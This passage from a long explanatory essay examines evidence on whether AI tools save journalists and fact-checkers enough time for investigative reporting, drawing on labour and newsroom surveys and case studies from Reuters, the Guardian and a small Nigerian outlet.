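Users whose employers encouraged chatbots earned about 9 per cent more than comparable non-users, but that gap existed before ChatGPT. After the launch, pay and hours changed by about the same amount in both groups. The results rule out average effects larger than 2 per cent. Workplaces that encouraged chatbots didn't grow or shrink differently from others, so there is no sign in the survey that employers had used the saved time to cut jobs by the end of 2024.

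This is strong evidence for the 11 occupations together and weaker evidence for journalism. Humlum and Vestergaard write that they found no significant effect in any occupation, but their charts of effects by occupation omit journalists. Waugh (2025), in *Study finds journalists are on AI frontline and yet to be*, reports that Humlum said in May 2025, just after an earlier version of the study appeared, that chatbots had had no significant effect on journalists' earnings or recorded hours. The survey included so few journalists that it could have missed a moderate effect. Official records may also miss small changes, since a salaried journalist who leaves ten minutes early will usually be recorded as working the same hours.

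The number of Danish journalists aged 22 to 25 fell after 2022, a worrying trend that also appeared among young workers in several of the other occupations. Its cause is harder to identify. Across the occupations as a whole, the workplaces that encouraged chatbots did not cause the decline, but comparing workplaces this way could miss employers who hired less because they expected AI to do the work later.

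### What better models could change

Both surveys took place in late 2024, when chatbots could draft and summarise but could not do the kind of overnight research that Caulfield's agent has done since. A journalist with the best current tools probably saves more than the average of one hour a week.

Better models mainly increase the time saved on each task. A newsroom's managers and finances determine how much of that time it keeps, and how much of what it keeps goes to investigations. Larger savings could also change what managers do. In a newsroom of 20 people, a saving of 2.5 per cent adds up to half a post, but it would be hard to cut a job when the saving is only 12 minutes a day for each person. A saving of 25 per cent adds up to five posts, and a publisher in financial trouble might cut some of them. The Danish finding that chatbots had not reduced staff therefore may not hold for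 tools that save ten times as much.

The same change could help investigations. An editor can't do much with 12 minutes a day, but could release five people for investigative work, or one person for a whole year. Better software makes both choices possible, and the 2024 surveys can't show which one publishers will make.

### Fact-checkers in 2025

The International Fact-Checking Network surveyed its members in February 2026 about the previous year. It found that 53.3 per cent of organisations had integrated AI tools into their work and another 27.7 per cent had tested them. The share that didn't use AI at all had fallen from 20 per cent to 5.1 per cent in a year.

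In the same year, 38.3 per cent of the organisations cut full-time staff, compared with 14.9 per cent in 2024, and only 23.4 per cent added any. They also covered fewer subjects. The survey asked which topics each organisation had checked, and the share fell for every one:

| Topic | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Social issues | 93.4% | 89.8% |
| Elections and political claims | 95.6% | 87.6% |
| Public health | 95.6% | 86.1% |
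| Climate science | 75.2% | 55.5% |
| Media reporting | 67.9% | 51.8% |
| Technology | 58.4% | 43.1% |
| Historical claims | 59.9% | 40.1% |

So much else happened in 2025 that the figures don't show whether AI led these organisations to do more fact-checking or less. They might have covered more topics if AI had saved them a lot of time and they had put it into more fact-checking, but they might also have bought software, dismissed staff and done less.

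Above all, 45.3 per cent of organisations reported lower revenue. In January 2025 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, announced that it would stop working with independent fact-checkers in the United States. Its fact-checking programme provided an average of 45.5 per cent of organisations' revenue in 2024 and 34.3 per cent in 2025. The share from TikTok's programme fell from 11.9 per cent to 5.1 per cent. The closure of USAID, the American government's aid agency, also reduced media funding in Eastern Europe, Asia, Africa and Latin America.

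Grants' average share of revenue rose slightly, from 45.3 to 46.2 per cent, but an organisation whose revenue fell could still have received less grant money. For example, if its revenue fell from $500,000 to $400,000 and its grants followed those averages, it would have received about $226,500 in grants the first year and $184,800 the second.

An organisation that loses its main funder may have to dismiss people whether or not it uses AI. It may also adopt AI because it has lost people. The published results don't show whether the organisations that integrated AI were the ones that cut staff. The two shares, 53.3 and 38.3 per cent, add up to less than 100, so it is possible that no organisation did both. To separate the effect of AI from that of lost funding, researchers would need to compare organisations that lost similar amounts of money, some with AI tools and some without.

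The same problem applies to positive results. Sixty-two per cent of the organisations reported larger audiences in 2025, but they were also making more short videos, so we would need better evidence to show that AI caused the growth.

The topic figures count organisations that covered a subject at least once, not the number of checks, so a team could have published just as many checks on fewer subjects. The network says it is unclear whether the organisations were short of resources or had deliberately narrowed their scope. The mix of respondents may also have changed. The share with more than 30 full-time staff doubled to 15.6 per cent, even though far more organisations cut staff than added them that year.

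The cuts affect where any saved time goes, even if nobody can say what AI did to staffing. An organisation of ten people that loses two of them loses 80 hours of work a week. If each of the remaining eight saves one hour a week, like the average Danish journalist who used chatbots, they recover eight of those hours. Each would have to save ten hours a week to maintain the old level of fact-checking, before anyone could start an investigation.

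Tools also cost money that could pay for staff. In the survey, 48.9 per cent of organisations named high costs as a difficulty in using AI, and about three-quarters had annual budgets below $500,000. If a sponsor withdraws, fact-checkers can lose both the software and the time savings, as the Arab fact-checkers did.

Funders can influence how an organisation uses the time it saves. Of the 85 organisations that answered a question about their income from Meta's programme, 37.7 per cent received more than half their revenue from it. An organisation that depends on payment for fact-checks has a reason to spend a free hour on another fact-check. A grant for investigations gives an organisation a reason to spend that hour on investigative work, whether or not it uses AI.

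### Publishers' plans for 2026

News executives say they want more investigations. In January 2026 the Reuters Institute published a survey of 280 news leaders from 51 countries and territories about their plans for the year. The share who planned to put more effort into original investigations and on-the-ground reporting exceeded the share who planned to put in less by 91 percentage points. Many also planned to cut back on general news, which they expected chatbots to supply to readers more cheaply.

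If publishers have carried out these plans, their reporters may have spent more time on investigations, including time that software saved. But publishers could also have found the hours by publishing less general news. A publisher that moves a reporter from rewriting agency stories to investigating a hospital gains an investigator without saving any time on fact-checking. An increase in investigations during 2026 would therefore not by itself show that automation had freed the time.

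The plans are also easy to endorse, because few editors would tell a survey that they wanted fewer investigations, and the answers committed nobody to a budget or a number of posts. The respondents were leaders, while the British journalists who complained of too many low-level tasks came from all ranks. To find out whether a plan had worked, a publisher would need to record how many days its reporters spent on investigations before and after it, and what work they dropped to make time.

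## What investigations need, and what machine learning gives them directly

Extra hours lead to more investigations only if a shortage of hours was limiting the number. Stanford economist James Hamilton studied 12,000 entries to an American investigative reporting contest for his book *Democracy's Detectives* (2016). He told Columbia Journalism Review (CJR), in *Book aims to pin down economic return on investigative reporting* (2017), that the average entry took six months to produce.

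If that means one person working full time, an average investigation takes about 1,000 hours. The small team in the earlier example gained about 50 hours a year for investigations, so it would need 20 years to gain enough time for one. If the editor gave investigations all the time the newsroom kept, the team would gain about 200 hours a year and need five years. The editor would also have to pool those hours, perhaps by releasing one person for five weeks, because it is hard to pursue an investigation for four hours a week.

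### What else an investigation needs

Spare hours are most useful for finding sources and winning their trust. Niamh McIntyre of the Bureau of Investigative Journalism in London told the Reuters Institute conference that her investigations rely on the laborious work of developing sources. She often approaches a technology company's lowest-paid workers, such as content moderators, who may be more willing to talk than their better-paid colleagues. With more time, a reporter could meet more of these people.

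Extra time helps less with documents someone is withholding. A reporter can write a freedom of information request in an hour and then wait months for an answer. Software can draft the request faster, but the agency can still refuse it. Hamilton notes that governments make investigations more expensive by resisting such requests. At 14 American federal agencies, he found that requests from the media had fallen by about a quarter, and those from local newspapers by nearly half.

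Some investigations need a specialist, such as an accountant or a forensic scientist. Most also need a lawyer to read the draft, since the people accused in it may sue. Software could speed up the lawyer's work by linking each damaging sentence to the source page that supports it, but the publisher still has to decide whether to take the risk.

Investigations also need money. Alessandra Galloni, the editor-in-chief of Reuters, gave some of the agency's costs in a lecture that appears in radioinfo's *The further news travels from a human reporter* (2026). Reuters has 70 people covering the war between Russia and Ukraine from both countries. An armoured vehicle costs $250,000, and safety gear costs the agency $1 million a year. Most investigations cost much less, but an editor still has to pay someone for months without knowing whether there will be a story.

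### Who pays and who benefits

In December 2008 the News & Observer, the Raleigh newspaper that later tried Duke's alerts, published a ten-article series on North Carolina's probation system. It reported that 580 people on probation had been convicted of killing someone between 2000 and 2008. The series took six months and cost $216,500. The state then changed its laws, policies and spending. Hamilton estimates that each dollar the newspaper spent produced $287 in net benefits to the public in the first year after the reforms took full effect, or about $62 million in all.

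The newspaper received almost none of this. Only 6 per cent of the state's households paid for its print edition, and people who were safer because of the reforms had no reason to send it money. Hamilton calculates that a tenth of the benefit would have been enough to nearly double the newsroom. Rivals can also repeat an investigation's findings within minutes, because American law does not allow anyone to copyright facts.

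Hamilton gave a second example in an interview with ProMarket, an economics publication. The Washington Post spent $400,000 on a series about shootings by the city's police. The police chief credited the newspaper with making him change policy, and the department spent $4 million on training. Fatal shootings fell from 12 to 4 the following year. At the $9 million that American officials then used as the value of a life, the calculation is:

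(8 × $9 million − $4 million) ÷ $400,000 = $170 in net benefits per dollar

Hamilton estimated it at about $150. Both figures hold only if the series caused the whole drop, but a number as small as 12 can change a lot from year to year by chance. Both examples are also unusually successful. Only slightly more than 1 per cent of the contest entries led to a new law, and nearly 15 per cent led to investigations by others. Newsrooms probably entered their best work, so the average investigation may achieve less.

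Even so, Hamilton's examples show why saving time may not be enough. If software had saved the News & Observer 200 hours at $50 an hour, the series would have cost $10,000 less, or about 5 per cent, and the newspaper would still have had to find $206,500. When money ran short in the recession of 2008–09, entries to the contest fell by 34.1 per cent compared with 2006–07. Shafer (2017), in *Where Did All the Investigative Journalism Go?*, treats the number of entries as a good guide to how much investigative reporting newsrooms produce.

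### Building software for one story

Machine learning can also help with the investigation itself. Charlie Beckett directs the JournalismAI project at the London School of Economics. In The AI and Journalism Q&A's *Charlie Beckett on AI and the Future of Journalism* (2026), he said that AI could help investigative reporters, whose work is "notoriously underfunded", get through data and complicated documents. But he expected journalists who do routine work to gain time for better journalism only "in an ideal newsroom". If software saves an investigative reporter a week of reading, the reporter can spend that week on the investigation without an editor having to reassign anyone.

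Until recently, this kind of help was expensive. Stray (2019), in *Making Artificial Intelligence Work for Investigative Journalism*, found that only a few investigations had used AI, and in fairly narrow ways. An investigation often involves a problem unique to that story, so there is no ready-made training data. The newsroom also can't spread the cost of a complex model over several projects. It may never need its probation model again, whereas a fact-checking organisation can use the same classifier on new transcripts every day.

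hours saved = (hours saved per story × number of stories) − hours spent building the tool

Suppose a tool takes 400 hours to build and saves 100 hours per story, after subtracting the time spent checking its output. It breaks even on the fourth story. A newsroom that uses it only once loses 300 hours.

Jonathan Stray, a computational journalist, saw more promise in preparing data, because every data story needs it. In *Making Algorithms Work for Reporting*, he writes that most of the work in a story that uses algorithms is getting and cleaning the data. One common task is record linkage, or working out whether two records refer to the same person or company. Two people may share a name, so the software also compares details such as addresses. Stray notes that journalists used automated record linkage on the Panama Papers, a huge leak about offshore companies.

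Large language models have since made tools faster to build. A newsroom can describe what to look for in ordinary words instead of labelling thousands of examples, and a model can write much of the code. If the tool in the example took 20 hours to build instead of 400, it would save 80 hours on its first story.

The New York Times has also found tasks that recur in otherwise different investigations, according to *Divining data* (Jordaan, 2025). Its reporters use an internal program called Cheatsheet, which looks like a spreadsheet. They upload public records, video transcripts or social media posts, then choose "recipes" for translating, summarising, classifying or extracting quotations, and can run several in a row. The newspaper describes the program in its Online Journalism Awards entry, *The New York Times's A.I. Toolkit for Investigative Journalism*. At Reuters, a journalist who is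 not a developer now runs 14 tools that he built, and dozens of colleagues use them, according to News Machines. *From iPhone Reviews to JFK*, The Wall Street Journal's entry for the same awards, describes uncovering secrets in 80,000 government documents "within hours". These are the newsrooms' own accounts, and two come from award entries, so they probably show the tools at their best.

Checking has not become faster at the same rate. Ryan McNeill, who works on investigations at Reuters, told the Reuters Institute conference that journalists must be able to justify every decision in their code, because otherwise they won't catch its errors. A reporter who can't read the code may need a colleague to review it, which adds to the hours spent on the tool.

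CNTI's *AI Applications in Investigative Journalism* also lists source confidentiality among the limits on using AI, along with money, poor data and a lack of technical expertise. Eurovision News Spotlight's *Mastering automated fact-checking* warns journalists not to upload a whistleblower's documents to public AI models. A newsroom may therefore have to run its software on its own computers, which takes more skill than using a chatbot.

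### Reuters and the Syrian security files

In October 2025, Reuters revealed that the government of Syria's former president, Bashar al-Assad, had secretly moved a mass grave to hide evidence of mass killings. Between 2019 and 2021, trucks carried thousands of bodies from Qutayfah, near Damascus, to a military site in the desert near Dhumair.

The lead came from Ammar Al Selmo, a board member of the White Helmets, which helps find and excavate mass graves. Local people had told them that the Qutayfah grave was empty, and a witness had reported convoys carrying bodies to Dhumair. According to Arab News' *Assad-era plot to hide thousands of Syria’s dead* (2025), which carries Reuters' own account, the White Helmets had checked neither report because they were short of staff and resources. More working hours might have helped here, but it was the White Helmets who lacked them.

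Reuters spoke to 13 people with direct knowledge of the transfers. A mechanic, Ahmed Ghazal, had repaired the trucks and once went to the desert site to fix one. He had kept quiet for years because he believed talking would get him killed. After Assad fell, he led the reporters to the grave.

Reporters had also photographed thousands of documents in an abandoned military police office. Galloni says the team used AI to turn 20,000 photographed pages into searchable text. Allison Martell, a Reuters journalist, built the system that translated, indexed and searched them. Such a system lets a reporter search for a name instead of reading every page.

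The name of Colonel Mazen Ismandar, who ran the transfers, appeared 73 times. His stamp was on papers that tracked prisoners to a military hospital and, after they died, to another hospital for storage. The papers do not mention mass graves, but witnesses linked him to the burials. Two of the people Reuters interviewed recalled that the written orders for the transfers described them as moving dirt and sand to a construction site, so even a perfect search of those orders would have found nothing about bodies.

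The team then needed physical evidence. It analysed more than 500 satellite images taken over more than a decade, which showed trenches appearing at Dhumair while those at Qutayfah were emptied. In August 2025 McNeill asked Lorna Dawson, a forensic soil scientist, whether science could support what the reporters had found, according to the James Hutton Institute's *How the Hutton’s Centre for Forensic Soil Science contributed to the identification* (2025). A drone operator took 4,865 photographs of the two sites, following a flight plan by the forensic geologist Benjamin Rocke. The soil around the Dhumair trenches was redder and darker than the undisturbed ground nearby, as it would be if someone had mixed in subsoil from Qutayfah. Dawson called this "one thread of evidence" in Cyprus Mail's *Forensic evidence points to Assad government's secret transfer of bodies across Syria* (2025). Only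 soil samples could confirm the match, but Reuters took none because it wanted to avoid disturbing a possible crime scene.

The Reuters Institute describes the investigation as relying heavily on AI-enabled analysis. That seems fair for the documents, but witnesses led reporters to the grave. At two minutes a page, an Arabic reader would have needed about 670 hours, or nearly 17 working weeks, to read 20,000 pages. The search tool could have saved most of that time, minus the hours spent building it and checking the translations. But without the tool, Reuters might have read only a sample. In that case, the tool would have saved fewer hours but helped the team find more.

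The rest of the project took a lot of work. Reuters had journalists working on it in Damascus, Beirut, Cairo, London and Toronto, and published the story almost eight months after Ghazal was photographed at the site. After publication, the Syrian government sent soldiers to guard the grave and opened a criminal investigation, according to L'Orient Today's *Assad-era mass grave revealed, criminal investigation opens*.

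Another Syrian investigation shows more clearly how machine learning can save labour. GIJN's *The Damascus Dossier* explains how technicians processed roughly 100,000 leaked photographs, many of them showing prisoners whom Assad's forces had tortured and killed. The software first collected dates and other details from the files and folders. It then looked for the white labels officials had added to the pictures, cropped them out and read the Arabic text. None of the material could leave the project's own machines, so the technicians ran the text recognition on a small Apple computer. They had to switch off its language correction because it kept changing prisoners' ID numbers into words.

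The technicians estimate that this replaced months of manual work. Reviewers also didn't have to look at every picture, because they saw only the label unless they chose to open the full photograph. Reviewers still had to correct the text by hand. The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ), the German broadcaster NDR and 24 other partners spent more than eight months on the wider leak, organising the files, consulting experts and interviewing the families of missing people.

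### The Guardian and a century of speeches

The Guardian used machine learning to find out whether members of Parliament had changed how they talked about immigration over the past century, and whether recent debates were comparable with those of the 1950s and 1960s. Its journalists could hardly have answered these questions by hand.

The Guardian's data scientists worked with its journalists and researchers at University College London on a custom model that measured attitudes to immigration. Ordinary sentiment analysis, which classifies text as positive or negative, would not have worked well because an angry speech about the mistreatment of refugees may be full of negative words and still favour immigration. The team also tested whether language models could help label the training examples without making the results less reliable. Vissens (2026), in *How the Guardian measured rhetorics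 toward immigration in Parliament*, says the collaboration lasted two years.

The paper *A Century of Immigration Rhetoric in the UK Parliament* applies this kind of analysis to House of Commons debates. It finds that Labour has spoken more positively about immigration than the Conservatives since the early 1960s, and that the gap widened in the early 1980s. Over the last 15 years, all the major parties have become more negative.

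Chris Moran of the Guardian told the Reuters Institute conference that the project "couldn't have been done without AI". He also said most of the work was building and tuning the model, which took more than a year. No newsroom would have paid people to read and score a century of debates, so the model did not free anyone from that job. If the project took the equivalent of two people working full time for a year, the same time could have gone into four investigations of average length. But data scientists and investigative reporters have different skills, so the Guardian could not simply have assigned one to do the other's work.

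The project also differs from most investigations because nobody was trying to hide the speeches, which Parliament publishes. The model revealed a pattern that no one could see by reading a few of them.

A newsroom starting today might not need a custom model. *Framing Migration* (2025) used existing language models to classify statements about migrants in British parliamentary debates. It also found Labour consistently more sympathetic than the Conservatives, with a recent shift towards talk of illegal immigration and border control. Journalists could probably get a first answer this way much sooner than the Guardian did. They would still have to test the model on speeches from different decades, because words change meaning and a model may misclassify older speeches.

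### Can fact-checkers become investigators?

Fact-checkers already have some of the skills investigations need, such as reading official statistics, tracing pictures and explaining their evidence. They may have less experience of protecting confidential sources or persuading a frightened witness to talk. Some organisations do both fact-checking and investigations. Maldita has investigated what it calls the TikTok polarisation industry, and Aos Fatos has reported on how lobbying by big technology companies influenced Brazilian lawmakers' positions on AI rules.

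Both organisations have also built AI tools, but this doesn't mean the tools freed time for their investigations. Maldita has software that finds claims, and Aos Fatos has a chatbot, Fátima, that answers questions from the public. Fátima saves staff time only if they would otherwise have answered those questions themselves. Aos Fatos was still developing Busca Fatos, a tool for checking live coverage, in March 2026, so it could not have freed time for investigations published before then.

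The Reuters Institute's account of the conference covers both the tools and the investigations but does not connect them. Grants, extra staff or publishing fewer fact-checks could each explain how the organisations found time for the investigations.

Fact-checking software may help investigations more by providing leads. If a tool shows the same false story appearing on hundreds of accounts, a reporter might ask who runs them and who pays. The software can also save investigators wasted work. Eurovision News Spotlight gives the example of a viral photograph that seems to show a senior official in an incriminating situation. Before starting a long forensic analysis, a reporter can search fact-check databases and find that a news agency in another region identified the picture as AI-generated weeks earlier.

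### The Colonist Report

Small newsrooms have fewer readers to share the cost of an investigation, so cheap software can make a bigger difference to them. The Colonist Report, which Elfredah Kevin-Alerechi founded in 2023, works with freelancers and covers mainly climate issues in Africa. After floods in Nigeria's Rivers State in October 2024, it used ChatGPT and Google's Gemini to go through 3,000 pages of government documents. The resulting story exposed the lack of support for flooded communities, according to Research to Action's *AI at work in one small Nigerian newsroom* (2025).

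At two minutes a page, one person would have needed 100 hours, or two and a half working weeks, to read those documents. A large newspaper could have assigned someone, but a small outlet might have had to drop the story. The Colonist Report also avoided the cost that Stray described, because it used general chatbots instead of building its own model.

Its reporters still had to check the results, especially because the story was about something missing. If a chatbot overlooked a page recording an aid payment, the newsroom could wrongly report that a community had received nothing. Kevin-Alerechi told the Reuters Institute conference that AI would improve investigative work but that journalists should not give it "100% trust".

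Her point that AI can't supply data nobody has collected applies to this story too. Government documents may show how much money officials set aside for flood relief, but if nobody recorded which families received any of it, a reporter has to visit the families and ask.
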